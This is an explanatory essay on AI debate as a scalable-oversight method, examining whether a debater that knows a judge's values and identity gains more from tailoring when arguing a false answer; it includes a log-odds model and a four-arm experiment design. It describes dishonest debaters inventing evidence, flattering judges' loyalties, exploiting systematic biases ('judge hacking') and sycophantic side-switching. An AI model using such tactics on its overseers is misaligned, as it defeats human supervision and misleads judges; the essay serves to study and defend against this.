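# Tailoring arguments to a judge's values and identity in adversarial persuasion

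## Debate, its judges, and what it means to tailor an argument

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker language model, decides which answer is right. Developers can then train the systems by rewarding the winner. Debate is part of scalable oversight, research that tries to keep human supervision useful on tasks where the supervisor could not have found the answer alone.

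Judges come to a debate with politics, loyalties and settled opinions. Tailoring means choosing the content, values, tone or claimed loyalties of an argument to suit what the debater knows about the judge. Trial lawyers and canvassers do this routinely, and a doctor may reasonably explain a diagnosis differently to a farmer and to an engineer. Tailoring becomes a problem for debate if it helps one side more than the other, because the side it helps might be defending a falsehood.

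### Why settle a question by debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge on their own. A machine can learn some tasks by copying a person's demonstrations. A person cannot show a robot with an unfamiliar body how to do a backflip, but can recognise a good one, so the machine can learn from human ratings instead. Ratings stop working when the supervisor cannot tell whether a result is good, as with a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the supervisor has never studied. A second system could point out flaws in the first one's work, but the supervisor may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real. The first system therefore has to be able to reply, and the second to respond to that reply, and continuing this exchange produces a debate.

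The paper supports the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. The analogy replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that it is fast. If one system presents a single argument x about a question q, H can settle questions in the class NP, where a "yes" always has a proof that is quick to check. If an opponent can then reply with y, the first debater has a winning case only if there is some x for which H(q, x, y) accepts whatever y the opponent picks. With up to a polynomial number of turns, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE. That class contains NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more, including who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable judge exists for each problem, and a developer who hires people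 as judges can't design them to suit the problem.

The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope training will settle where each system's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in 2019, wanted honest strategies to have "a fundamental, systematic advantage", with judges finding the right answer more than 90% of the time. Their early free-form debates on physics puzzles, with people as the debaters, did not meet this standard. The dishonest side avoided questions or pretended not to understand them, and it often gained control of how the judge broke the problem down, so that a series of individually true statements led to the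 wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, say explicitly that debate depends on the judge. Ideally the judge would have no prior leaning, but real judges tend to favour information that fits their leanings, so it is uncertain whether truthful arguments have the advantage that debate needs.

### How a debate runs, and how consultancy differs

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Both systems see the question, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. They then take turns making short statements. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when neither side can add anything that would change the judge's mind, or when it reaches a fixed limit. The judge then picks a winner, and the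 game is zero-sum. The debate stays short because the debaters follow a single line of disagreement to a point the judge can check, rather than going through the beaches, the weather in February or the case for Hawaii.

In that version, the systems choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, as Irving and colleagues did in their first test, reasoning that if an honest debater beats every liar, honesty must be the best strategy. The debater assigned the true answer is then called honest and its opponent dishonest, regardless of what either system would say on its own.

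Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used a format that is fairly typical of recent work. Two copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o argued over whether a statement about COVID-19 was true. The human judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. In each of three rounds, both debaters spoke and then the judge could question either of them. After the third round, the judge answered again. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, controlled the format more tightly. Both sides wrote at the same time, with three turns each of at most 100 words, and the researchers prepared every debate in both orders so that neither side benefited from its position on the page.

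To test whether the opponent adds anything, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which has no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline, and later studies adopted it. A single AI argues for an assigned answer, which is right half of the time, and the judge may ask it questions. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore does no better than chance. Carro and colleagues use consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training of language models on human ratings, in which a person looks at one system's output and nobody argues back. The lack of an opponent matters considerably for tailoring, because a consultant with a false answer can flatter the judge's loyalties without being contradicted, while an opponent in a debate can expose the flattery or flatter the judge too.

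### What a debater can fit to the judge

People who worry about persuasive AI often conflate several kinds of tailoring that have quite different consequences for the truth. The mildest is changing which values an argument appeals to. For example, an argument for protecting a forest can appeal to preventing harm to animals or to keeping the nation's land unspoiled, while proposing the same protection. Psychologists call this moral reframing when the audience would normally reject the position, and they have tested it in experiments on political persuasion.

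A debater can also change which group it seems to belong to. A language model can use the vocabulary of people from a particular church or town, cite the sources they cite, and complain about the same officials, even though it has no church or home town itself. This can work without changing any premise of the argument, because the judge is responding to who seems to be speaking.

Debaters can also tailor an argument through their choice of evidence. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters a pool of web sources for each claim, some factual and some containing misinformation, and let them choose what to quote. An honest debater could replace an accurate source that the judge would distrust with another accurate one. The dishonest debater could also mislead the judge by quoting sources in the pool that endorsed the false version of the claim.

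A system can also fit the answer itself to its audience. When a chatbot does this by agreeing with the user's view, researchers call it sycophancy. Any system that picks its own side can do it, including the consultant in open consultancy, a variant that Recchia and colleagues describe in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for. Debaters in the original debate game can do it too. Irving and colleagues counted free choice as a safeguard because no debater then has to lie, but it would also let both systems settle on whatever a judge with firm convictions already thinks. Assigning the answers prevents this. One debater must argue for the true answer and the other for the false one, whatever the judge prefers, so they can tailor only the values they appeal to, the group they appear to belong to and the evidence they present.

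Tailoring an argument requires knowing something about the judge. Experimenters sometimes give debaters this information. In one part of their study, Rahman and colleagues used language models as judges, each playing a person with a particular background. They gave the debaters a profile of that person, which included age, gender, income, religion and political stance, followed by answers to thirteen yes-or-no questions about COVID-19. They told the debaters to keep this persona in mind and "use it to your advantage". Carro and colleagues, by contrast, withheld their judges' prior beliefs from the debaters. Outside the laboratory, debaters could learn about a judge from an account history or from the judge's own questions during a debate.

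### A cloth mask and a distrustful judge

We can expect tailoring to matter because people do not weigh all evidence alike. Kahan's *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* defines identity-protective cognition as the tendency to credit and dismiss evidence selectively, in patterns that match the beliefs common in one's group. People depend on friends, family and colleagues for company and often for a living. Taking the wrong side on a question that the group treats as a sign of membership can do them serious harm, while being wrong about the science usually does them none. So they look for faults in unwelcome studies and accept welcome ones with little scrutiny. On the issues that provoke this reasoning, Kahan argues, the people best at avoiding misconceptions about science are also the most divided along cultural lines. Other researchers doubt that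 group loyalty explains so much, and attribute more of the public's disagreement with scientists to a lack of scientific knowledge.

The study by Rahman and colleagues includes the true statement that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking bacterial and viral aerosols. Suppose a debate about this statement has a judge who distrusts health authorities and takes pride in managing without them.

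An honest debater arguing plainly would say that laboratory tests favour surgical masks and that the public-health agencies agree. But this judge would, if anything, take the agencies' agreement as a reason to look for flaws in the laboratory evidence.

The same debater could argue from self-reliance. It might tell the judge to look at the material rather than take any agency's word for what protects their family. Manufacturers choose the fabric in surgical masks for its ability to stop fine droplets, but they don't choose T-shirt fabric for that purpose. A person who means to look after their own household uses the tool that works. The claim and the fact supporting it stay the same, but the argument no longer appeals to an authority the judge does not accept.

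The dishonest debater can also appeal to self-reliance. It might argue that officials want everyone to believe that only a stamped factory product can keep them safe. People have looked after themselves with cloth and a sewing machine for generations, it might add, and a tightly woven homemade mask works just as well, without the wait for a delivery. This false answer is itself flattering to the judge, because it implies that their own handiwork is as good as the official product. The honest debater had to explain how buying a mask fits with self-reliance. However, the claim that a homemade mask works "just as well" is false, and the honest debater has a turn in which to say so.

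A judge's identity is only loosely tied to which answer suits them. The sceptical judges whom Rahman and colleagues recruited thought that masks do not work, and such judges may be glad to hear that cloth ones are poor. Rahman and colleagues use the statement to show that someone who believes, correctly, that masks help may still misjudge a specific claim about which masks help more. An answer can be identity-congruent, meaning that it suits the judge's loyalties and values, and also be true. The truth can suit a judge on one question and clash with their loyalties and values on the next.

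### Errors open to both sides and errors that favour falsehood

A judge who is swayed by tailoring is making a mistake, but the mistake does not necessarily favour the false answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, give an example of a weakness that either debater can exploit. They wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches with a rhetorical trick, such as padding or needless jargon. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 human judges, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used the trick. The speeches were not tailored to individual judges. The analysis also estimated a single shift for both sides, so it does not show whether the tricks helped accusers of the innocent more than accusers of the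 guilty.

A side's tailoring gain is how much further tailoring moves the verdict towards that side than its best untailored argument would. If both debaters tailor and each gains ten points, the gains should roughly cancel. If the honest debater gains five points and the dishonest one gains fifteen, accuracy suffers even though both had the same information about the judge. The differential gain is the dishonest debater's tailoring gain minus the honest debater's, and tailoring harms accuracy when this difference is positive.

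A judge's random mistakes matter little, since more judging tends to average them out, but consistent mistakes are harder to deal with. The UK AI Security Institute's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains why. A judge might be wrong on only one in a hundred of the questions people normally meet, but debaters choose which questions their argument comes down to, and trained debaters might mostly choose ones the judge gets wrong. Carro and colleagues call exploiting a judge's biases in this way "judge hacking". Adding judges does not automatically help. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that juries are useful when jurors err independently, but can make matters worse when jurors share a bias. Jurors with the same politics, for example, are likely to share several biases.

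Even a consistent bias, however, does not inherently favor false claims. A judge's distrust of health authorities leads to mistakes when the authorities are right but helps the judge when they are wrong. Whether the bias reduces accuracy over many debates depends on how often the truth conflicts with the judge's loyalties and how well an honest debater can reduce that conflict.

Irving and colleagues raised an early form of the problem when they asked whether any reply could succeed against a false statement that the judge already believes. They expected skilled debaters to influence the judge's belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They wrote that this would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise, but they did not say which was more likely. When both debaters know who the judge is and can argue in the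 judge's own terms, does the one with the false answer gain more from it?

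## Three answers to whether tailoring favours the false side

Knowing the judge might help a debater with a false answer more than it helps the honest opponent, help both about equally, or hardly help either. Since 2019, debate researchers have published concerns that judges' biases could help the false side. The other two answers are more reassuring, but their premises come from research on other questions, so anyone defending them has to build the argument from several sources.

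### The false side gains more

Irving and Askell (2019) wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* to recruit psychologists and others to test debate on people. They treated when debate rewards honesty mainly as a question about the judge, whereas Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical framework for studying it.

They imagine a judge who has biases but corrects for them once a debater points them out. Debates before this judge could produce unbiased results. They then imagine a judge who welcomes anything that reinforces a bias, accepts misleading evidence that fits it, and will not listen to an explanation of what is wrong with that evidence. They write that the best possible debater before this second judge "might be quite malicious" and would win with convincing arguments for wrong answers.

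Irving and Askell suggest that debate leads to the truth if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and makes the judge's errors worse if it is below. They call the threshold an intuition and allow that it may differ widely between questions. That variation would make tailoring dangerous. A judge could be well above the threshold on whether astronomers have photographed a black hole and well below it on whether a vaccine is safe, because their friends and neighbours care only about the vaccine. A debater who knows the judge's loyalties can guess which questions the judge is likely to get wrong and steer the argument towards them.

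This can happen without anyone intending it. Irving and Askell point out that a system trained on human data may learn no standard of truth apart from the answers people say are best. Their example is a system that learns to put policy arguments in coded racial language because they sound more convincing that way. They also warn against testing judges with randomly chosen debaters, since honest debaters might win only because nobody in the experiment had practised lying.

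So far all this could help either side, but the pessimist also claims that the dishonest debater has more material to work with. In the debate about cloth masks, the honest debater has laboratory results showing that the judge's homemade mask is worse, which it can put kindly but can't change. The dishonest debater can look for whatever would please this judge most, quote the few studies that point the wrong way and, if no real evidence suits, make something up. It can give a churchgoer and a trade unionist different made-up reasons for believing the same falsehood, while the honest debater has one set of facts for both of them.

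*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) supplies several premises for this argument. It describes five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI: people's judgement is biased and shifts with context, their values differ and conflict, their attention is limited, they reason poorly about how things might have gone otherwise, and they cannot verify work beyond their expertise. A judge whose verdict shifts with context will probably respond to framing, one who lacks expertise may miss an invented fact, and one short of attention may take in a pleasing claim and skim the correction. But these weaknesses affect supervision generally, and a pessimist still has to show that they help a false answer more than a true one.

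In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list distortions that contaminate human feedback, including people's habit of ending a search once they find an acceptable option. This habit is one possible link between tailoring and the success of false arguments, because a false argument that flatters the judge may only have to be good enough to stop them looking further.

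Models also seem to respond to who is judging. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models that could choose which side to defend were much more likely to switch sides when the judge's persona opposed their original choice. A debater assigned an answer can't switch, but it can still tailor its argument to the judge. Liu and colleagues expect personalization to create more opportunities for manipulation.

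The pessimist's weakest assumption is that the honest debater is bound to the facts. A debater with the true answer can still lie about the evidence for it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes a debate in which the honest debater lied about the story under discussion and lost because the opponent exposed the lie. The prospect of a reply is therefore mostly what keeps either side to the facts, and the pessimist has to assume that the reply fails when a made-up claim suits the judge. It would fail with Irving and Askell's stubborn judge, but they left the question of how many real judges are like that to experiment.

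### Tailoring cancels out or helps the truth

Experimenters usually run two copies of the same model against each other. When Rahman and colleagues supplied a profile of the judge, they gave it to both debaters. Neither copy should then be better at reading the judge. If an appeal to self-reliance works, both can find it. A judge who hears both cases framed in terms of their own moral values then has to choose on some other basis, which might be the evidence.

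An optimist can go further and argue that tailoring should most help the debater whose answer clashes with the judge's loyalties. That debater loses support that its evidence should have earned, and moral reframing might win some of it back. A debater whose answer already suits the judge has little to gain, because the judge is receptive even to its plain argument. When the truth is unwelcome, tailoring should therefore help the honest debater more, and these are the debates the judge is most likely to get wrong without it.

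By the same reasoning, however, tailoring can also help a falsehood. When the truth suits the judge, the dishonest debater is defending the unwelcome answer and has the most to gain from tailoring. Tailoring would then lower accuracy in debates where the judge was already leaning towards the truth. The optimist can't assume that the truth is usually the unwelcome answer.

Knowing the judge may also help an honest debater more than a liar, because the honest debater needs to be understood. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, in which a lay judge who had misunderstood the question picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the misunderstanding. In a later debate on a different question, they let a judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged the debate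 correctly identified who was telling the truth. Two informal debates are weak evidence, and they concern knowing what a judge has misunderstood, which is different from knowing how the judge votes. But the same thing could happen more generally, since an honest debater has to find and correct misunderstandings that a liar can leave alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) provide further support in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They found that judges became more accurate when debaters became more persuasive. If tailoring is just another persuasive skill, it might have the same effect. But the debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Probably few judges had any loyalty to either answer, so we can learn little from this result about cases where the truth conflicts with a judge's values or identity.

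An optimist could also cite *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. If models argue best for what they already believe, and those beliefs are mostly true, the honest side should usually have the better advocate. However, the study used questions of opinion, which have no correct answers. Training might also erode this advantage, because it would reward a debater for winning with whichever answer it was assigned.

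Finally, an appeal to identity may look worse once an opponent points it out. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which researchers answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, some with White-sounding names and others with African American-sounding ones. The name changed the chance of a response even when everything else was the same. They suggest adding a few steps of debate to a task like this. A case against a candidate that rested on the name might seem plainly racist and turn at least some judges against it. This example favours the optimist because many people are ashamed of racial prejudice, whereas a judge who is proud of distrusting health officials won't be embarrassed when a debater mentions it.

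### Tailoring matters little

Perhaps framing does little for either side. On this account, people change their minds when they learn something, and an argument persuades mainly through its information density, the number of relevant facts for its length. Knowing that the judge is a retired soldier who goes to church gives a debater no facts about masks. Both debaters would therefore gain almost nothing from tailoring, and the difference between their gains would also be close to zero.

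Carro and colleagues offer some support for this when they suggest that debate helps most by supplying information the judge lacks. Their human judges read about subjects such as bioprinted organs and exoplanets and became more accurate without any tailoring. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, many judges changed their answers about COVID-19, a contested subject, and they moved more readily towards the truth. About three quarters of those who began with a wrong answer changed it after a single consultant argued for the right one, while about half of those who began with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it.

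The detective-story debates suggest the same thing. Liu and colleagues report that judges who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who relied on other things, such as motive. This is only a correlation, and careful readers may have been more likely both to mention the physical evidence and to get the answer right.

However, the side that offers more facts is not necessarily the honest one. Irving and Askell built a game in which two people look at a photograph and argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the picture, only the rectangles the players draw on it and a single pixel that each reveals at the end. In informal play the honest side usually won. They noticed that the judge could make the game too easy by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because the honest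 player can read them off the picture while a human liar struggles to invent them quickly. They treated this as a flaw in the experiment because it might not apply to AI debaters. A language model can write fifty invented facts about as quickly as fifty real ones. Someone who thinks tailoring matters little can therefore still think that debate fails.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate helps less when judges must revise an existing belief than when they only lack information. They offer this to explain why their language-model judges gained less from debate than earlier ones did. If it also applies to people, facts may decide debates about exoplanets but have much less influence on debates about vaccines. Identity matters most on questions where judges have already made up their minds.

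Facts and tailoring are also hard to separate entirely. An honest debater who quotes a textile engineer instead of a health agency the judge distrusts fits the argument to the judge but also changes the information in it. The claim that tailoring matters little is therefore easier to defend for values, tone and claimed loyalties than for the choice of evidence.

### Four points of disagreement

Whether reframing works for unwelcome positions matters most to the optimist, who needs the honest debater to have some way to overcome the judge's resistance. The evidence would have to show that reframing gets people to accept a conclusion they would otherwise reject, not just that they like hearing their own values. In a debate, reframing would also have to work while an opponent reminds them why they dislike the conclusion.

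The less tailoring changes verdicts, the less it matters which side it favours. If a full profile of the judge shifts one verdict in a hundred, tailoring does little harm even if the false side gets most of the gain. Experiments can also overstate the gain when they compare a tailored message with a carelessly written generic one, since the tailored message may win only because someone worked harder on it.

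The pessimist's distinctive claim is that falsehoods fit an identity more easily than truths do. Given a particular judge and a question with one true and one false answer, a debater would find it easier to find or make up a case for the false answer that pleases the judge. This is different from claiming that people in some group believe many false things. If the pessimist is wrong, the dishonest debater's freedom to invent is less of an advantage than it seems.

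An opponent can also reply to an appeal to identity by exposing it, correcting the facts behind it or making another appeal. Liu and colleagues could not fully test the effect of such replies, because they added a trick to one side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged. Judges who correctly identified the side using the trick were less likely to vote for it, but fewer than a third identified it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that an extra turn for rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge. But a judge with too little skill may need something different from a judge with a strong loyalty. If replies reliably undo framing, the false side gains little from tailoring, even if flattering falsehoods are easy to write.

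The table sets out what someone holding each view should expect to find.

| Point of disagreement | The false side gains more | Tailoring cancels out or helps the truth | Tailoring matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does reframing work for unwelcome positions? | Weakly, because judges still resist the conclusion | Yes, enough to win back judges whom the plain argument loses | Barely, once the facts are the same |
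| How large is the gain from knowing the reader? | Large, and larger for the dishonest debater | Similar for both sides, or largest for the side with the unwelcome answer | Close to zero for both sides |
| Do falsehoods fit an identity more easily? | Yes, because a debater can invent or select whatever suits | No, or not by enough to outweigh honest reframing | Possibly, but a better fit changes few verdicts |
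| Does an opponent's reply undo the framing? | Often not, because judges dismiss unwelcome corrections | Yes, by exposing the appeal or matching it | There is little to undo, and replies help by adding facts |

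## A simple model of when tailoring lowers accuracy

Reframing an unwelcome position might make it only slightly more persuasive, and falsehoods might fit a judge's identity only slightly better than truths do. Whether such small effects produce many wrong verdicts depends on how they combine with the evidence and the judge's loyalties. A short formula can show how they combine. It extends the framework of Kovařík and Carey, who asked when the best way to win a debate is to give the true answer.

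### Debate as a game

In Kovařík and Carey's framework, the state of the world is random, and both debaters can see it but the judge cannot. The debate then runs much like Irving and colleagues' original game, except that the judge can run one experiment, such as checking a single fact, before picking the winner. The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. A debate is truth-promoting if this error is zero in every possible world when both debaters play as well as they can.

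They proved most of their results for a simplified version called feature debate. The world is a list of numbers, called features, and the question is about some quantity that depends on them. Debaters reveal one feature with each argument. They tell the truth about it, because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how common each possible world is, updates them correctly, and will listen to N arguments from each side.

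If the answer depends on no more than N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. If it depends on even one more, the debate can fail to promote truth. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all eleven of its cables are sound, and they are, but each debater has only ten turns. The honest debater can show the judge ten sound cables while its opponent brings up irrelevant facts, such as the color of the paint. A judge who thinks an unseen cable is as likely to be broken as sound will then give the bridge an even chance of being safe. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one answer takes a longer argument to defend than the other. They also describe distracting evidence, which takes one turn to raise and one or more to explain away. Knowing a judge's loyalties could help a debater find such distractions, since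 people are probably slow to dismiss an accusation against someone they already distrust.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably far from truth-promoting if swapping the speaking order changes the result a great deal. Liu and colleagues found a large order effect among the people who judged their detective stories. Of these verdicts, 63% were correct when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In feature debate the last speaker has the advantage, though Kovařík and Carey allow that first impressions might reverse this in real debates.

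They left biased judges mostly to future work. They suggested giving the judge a mistaken prior, meaning wrong beliefs about how common each possible world is before anyone speaks, and working out who wins. They warned that failures they had proved only for the worst possible worlds "might become the norm with a biased judge". But if the debate is long enough for one debater to reveal every feature that matters, the judge reaches the truth even from a mistaken prior, unless that prior rules the truth out.

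A judge who gives the evidence itself the wrong weight is harder to help. Later theorists have mostly worked on other problems. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), for example, lists work on how a judge with limited resources can check complicated claims, and on how an honest debater can win without having more computing power than its opponent.

### Adding identity to the evidence

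One special case in the framework suits the problem of tailoring well because it treats arguments as independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Their effects on the judge add up when belief is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Log-odds of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 50%, 73% and 88%. The judge's final log-odds are the prior log-odds, plus the strongest evidence one side can present in its turns, minus the strongest evidence the other side can present in its turns.

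Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, uses the same arithmetic to explain where identity affects reasoning. A fair-minded reader multiplies the prior odds of a claim by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the new evidence fits the claim than the alternative. In Kahan's example, a study with a ratio of 3 raises two unbiased readers' confidence that humans are the main cause of climate change, one from 33% to 60% and the other from 1% to 3%.

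Identity-protective cognition distorts this ratio because people set it by whether the evidence suits their group. In an experiment Kahan describes, people rated whether well-credentialed scientists were experts on subjects such as global warming and gun control, and their ratings depended heavily on whether the scientist took their own group's side. Multiplying the odds by a biased ratio is the same as adding a term to the log-odds, so a judge's loyalties can be included in the sum as one more term.

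Kahan distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which people weigh evidence by what they already believe. The difference matters because a debater cannot change what the judge believed beforehand, but may be able to change what an answer implies about the judge's group. In another experiment Kahan describes, people who favoured free markets rated evidence of global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological remedy that would not require limits on commerce. People who distrusted markets found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading that emission limits should be stricter.

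The following formula is an illustration, and the values used with it do not come from an experiment:

log-odds of a correct verdict = e + a·s + tT − tF

The truth's evidential edge, e, is how far the evidence alone favours the true answer. The judge's identity pulls with strength a, and s gives the direction of that pull: +1 when the true answer fits the judge's identity and −1 when it clashes. The debater with the true answer gains tT from tailoring and the debater with the false answer gains tF, so the differential gain is tF − tT.

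The log-odds in this model describe how often judges of a certain kind give the right verdict, whereas Kovařík and Carey's describe what one judge believes. Researchers already score debaters in much the same way with chess-style Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings sets the odds of a win. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives each model one rating for supervising and another for evading supervision. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) rates five debaters separately for arguing correct and incorrect answers before a language-model judge. All five had higher ratings when arguing for the correct answer, and the gap between a debater's two ratings corresponds to the edge e. An edge of 0.85 would be a gap of about 148 Elo points.

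### Working through the numbers

Suppose e is 0.85 and a is 0.6. When the truth fits the judge, the log-odds are 0.85 + 0.6 = 1.45, and accuracy is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.45)), or 81%. When the truth clashes, the log-odds are 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25, and accuracy is 56%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, judges are right 69% of the time. If tailoring gives both debaters the same gain, tT and tF cancel and accuracy does not change, however large the gain.

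The table shows what happens when one debater gains 0.5 and the other 0.2. For comparison, the untailored rhetorical tricks in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates moved the log-odds by about 0.37.

| Who gains more from tailoring | Accuracy when the truth fits the judge | Accuracy when the truth clashes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 81% (log-odds 1.45) | 56% (0.25) | 69% |
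| The side whose answer fits the judge | 85% (1.75) | 49% (−0.05) | 67% |
| The side whose answer clashes | 76% (1.15) | 63% (0.55) | 70% |
| The dishonest debater, on every question | 76% (1.15) | 49% (−0.05) | 62% |

If tailoring works best for an answer that already suits the judge, average accuracy falls by only two points, but accuracy where the truth clashes with the judge's identity falls from 56% to 49%, slightly worse than chance. Optimists about moral reframing hope that the debater with the unwelcome answer gains more. In that case, accuracy rises to 63% where the truth clashes with the judge's identity, but falls somewhat where it fits. In both cases tailoring has the same effect as changing a, the pull of identity, which rises from 0.6 to 0.9 when the welcome side gains more and falls to 0.3 when the unwelcome side does.

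The pessimist expects tailoring to help the dishonest debater more than the honest one, whether or not the dishonest answer suits the judge. Accuracy then falls on both kinds of question, by about six points on average.

### Why the average can mislead

Tailoring could lower average accuracy by only two points while widening the gap, from 25 points to 36, between questions where the truth fits the judge's values and questions where it clashes with them. An experimenter who reported only the average might conclude that tailoring hardly matters. Gains on the first kind of question offset most of the losses on the second, but not all, because the same change in log-odds moves a percentage further near 50% than near 80%. A single question that divides the public could produce the same pattern, with one group of judges becoming more accurate and the other less.

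The harm also depends on which questions are debated. With these numbers, tailoring that favours the welcome answer lowers average accuracy once the truth is unwelcome to the judge on more than about 36% of questions. If it is unwelcome on 80% of them, accuracy falls from 61% to 56%. A developer could easily end up with such a mix by using debate mainly for questions that people tend to get wrong, or by having debaters who steer towards unwelcome truths.

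So far both debaters have had information about the judge. If only one has it, nothing offsets that debater's gain. Suppose a profile of the judge is worth 0.5 to a debater whose answer fits the judge and 0.2 to one whose answer clashes. Giving the profile to the dishonest debater alone lowers average accuracy from 69% to 61%, and giving it to the honest debater alone raises it to 74%. This kind of loss comes from unequal access and is not evidence that falsehoods are easier to tailor. Developers can reduce it by giving both debaters the same information, although one might still learn more from the judge's questions.

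### An experiment with four arms

To measure the differential gain, researchers would need to run the same questions under four conditions, or arms: neither debater receives the judge's profile, only the honest debater does, only the dishonest debater does, or both do. Debaters without a profile should have as much time and as many drafts as those with one, so that tailored arguments are compared with the best untailored ones. Each side should also speak first in half the debates, given the size of the order effect Liu and colleagues found. The table shows the illustrative model's predictions if a profile is worth 0.5 to the welcome side and 0.2 to the unwelcome side.

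| Who tailors | Truth fits the judge | Truth clashes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 81% | 56% | 69% |
| Only the honest debater | 88% | 61% | 74% |
| Only the dishonest debater | 78% | 44% | 61% |
| Both debaters | 85% | 49% | 67% |

The honest debater's gain is how much accuracy rises above its level with no tailoring when only the honest debater tailors, which is 5.7 points before rounding. The dishonest debater's gain is how much accuracy falls below that level when only the dishonest debater tailors, which is 7.9 points. The differential gain is therefore 2.2 points.

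Some of that difference is an artefact of using percentages. If both debaters gained 0.35 in log-odds on every question, the honest debater's gain would still be 6.6 percentage points and the dishonest debater's 7.3. Researchers can avoid this by calculating gains in log-odds, separately for questions where the truth fits and questions where it clashes. In the example, the honest debater gains 0.3 more than its opponent where the truth fits and 0.3 less where it clashes.

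The arm in which both debaters tailor tests the formula's assumption that the two gains add up. They might not, because an opponent who also knows the judge could be better at exposing a tailored appeal.

Rahman and colleagues ran two of these arms with language models as judges. Accuracy was 78.5% when both debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when neither did. The similar figures could mean that neither debater gained much from knowing the persona, or that both gained a lot and their gains cancelled out. Finding out which would require running the one-sided arms. Liu and colleagues studied generic tricks instead of tailoring, and ran the equivalent of every arm except the one in which both debaters tailor.

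### How many verdicts the experiment needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of observations needed to detect a difference between two scores. Applied to two arms with separate verdicts, it becomes:

verdicts per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance in one arm + variance in the other) / difference²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, the usual significance level. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the experiment would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. A verdict is either right or wrong, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. The cautious choice is to use the largest possible variance, which is 0.25 and occurs at 50% accuracy. Detecting a five-point change in accuracy then takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 verdicts in each arm.

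Comparing the two one-sided gains takes more verdicts, because each gain is a difference between two arms. The differential gain equals twice the accuracy with no tailoring, minus the accuracy when only the honest debater tailors, minus the accuracy when only the dishonest one does. Doubling a quantity quadruples its variance, so the total variance is (4 + 1 + 1) × 0.25 = 1.5. Detecting a differential gain of five points therefore takes 7.84 × 1.5 / 0.0025, or about 4,700 verdicts per arm, and nearly 19,000 across all four. Putting twice as many judges in the arm with no tailoring as in each one-sided arm would cut the total for those three arms from about 14,100 verdicts to 12,500. Estimating the differential gain separately for questions where the truth fits the judge's values and questions where it clashes with them would take the full number of verdicts for each type.

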